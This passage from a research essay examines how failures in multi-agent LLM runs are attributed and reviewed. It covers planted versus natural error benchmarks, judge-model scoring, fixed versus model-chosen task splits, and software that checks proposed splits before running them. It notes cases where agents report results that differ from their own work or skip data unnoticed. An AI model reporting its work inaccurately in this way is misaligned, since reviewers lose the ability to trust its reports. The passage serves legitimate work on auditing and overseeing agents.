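But planted errors can look different from real ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words in each step's reasoning. Without comparing steps, it found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs by two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one run, an agent claimed that a book was ready to be put in place, contradicting a note in an earlier step that the book wasn't there. The classifier picked the right step without seeing the earlier one, so it can't have relied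 on the contradiction.

Training models on these labels made the problem worse. Xu and Gao trained two models on runs from one of the systems, in which the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. These models scored nearly 100%, and GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. But when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4.

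Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors. A classifier that saw only one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures, and they came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain some of the classifier's lower score on them. Even so, a high score on planted errors is poor evidence that a method will find natural ones.

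Some researchers also test whether a model can explain a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models give a reason for each faulty step and propose what the agent should have done, and GPT-5.1 scores these answers against human annotations. Two other judge models ranked the tested models in a very similar order, which makes the ranking more credible, but all three judges could still favor explanations that sound convincing.

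### Is a fixed split easier to debug?

None of the studies above compares how well people or models find errors in a fixed split and a model-chosen split of the same task. The TraceElephant results for the two teams come closest, and they are almost identical. But the two sets of failed runs, while drawn from the same two benchmarks, don't cover the same tasks. More importantly, both systems use model-chosen splits. Magentic-One's developer fixed only who is on the team, and its orchestrator still decides during the run how to divide each task.

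In Who&When, the logs from generated teams had at most ten steps. That left fewer steps to check for an error, which may be why these teams seem easier to debug in the results.

A researcher could test this directly with the file of 3,000 questions by saving real runs of the 30-batch recipe and of a model-written program, where a subcall mislabelled the same questions in both. The researcher could then measure how often reviewers found the mistake in each and how long they took. Natural mistakes would avoid the problem that Xu and Gao found with planted ones.

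A fixed recipe may not always be easier to check, because its steps may be too large. Suppose batch 17 has 100 questions and 31 are about locations, but the model reports 41. The record shows only the total for each of the six categories, so a reviewer has to classify all 100 questions again to find the error. If a model-written program asked for a label for each question, the record would include the wrong labels.

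Code that a model writes can also be more exact evidence than a prose description. In the run on 3,182 questions described earlier, one loop covered at most the first 1,000. A reader of the code can see that the loop skips the rest, whereas an agent might report only that it had counted the questions. A reviewer can also rerun the code on the saved replies from the subcalls. In the run where Qwen3-Coder built a list of 8,515 pairs and then typed out a different answer, comparing the two shows that at least one error came after the list was finished.

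Reading the code can verify only the part of the task that the code carries out. The code may add up the labels correctly, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the subcalls assigned the right labels. A list of subcalls can mislead if it is read without the surrounding code, because some may be dummies like those Dahal and colleagues saw. A reviewer also has to read a new program for each run, while one careful review of a fixed recipe can cover thousands of runs.

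### Checking a split before it runs

Some systems let the model propose a split but have ordinary software check or run it. In SemaClaw, a framework for personal assistants, the model first writes a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. A scheduler with fixed rules then runs the graph. Zhu and colleagues argue that this keeps the flexibility of a model-chosen split while making the process easier to follow and failures easier to contain. The software also asks for explicit permission before high-risk actions, such as some changes to files.

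GAD, the system in which splitting helped on tasks that had run into an obstacle, instead builds its graph during the run. When its controller rejects a proposed split, it leaves the graph unchanged and returns an explanation, so the agent can revise the request or do something else.

Such a program is good at catching structural mistakes. If a model proposed dividing the 3,000 questions into lines 1–1,000, 1,001–2,000 and 2,001–2,900, a short script could reject the split because it leaves out 100 questions. But the script couldn't detect that the ibuprofen question needs a subquestion about other medicines. Similarly, GAD's controller requires a proposal to cite an earlier step as evidence, but it checks only that the step exists, not that it justifies the split.

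GAD's final check against the original goal is another safeguard against omissions. Shen and colleagues require the reviewing model to address every acceptance condition and cite evidence for each. If there are no tests to run, the system depends entirely on this review, and the reviewer might miss the same subquestion that the model missed when it proposed the split.

A person with the right knowledge could catch the omission by reading the proposed subtasks. This is easier in SemaClaw, where the whole graph exists before any work begins, than in GAD, where new subtasks can appear at any point in the run.
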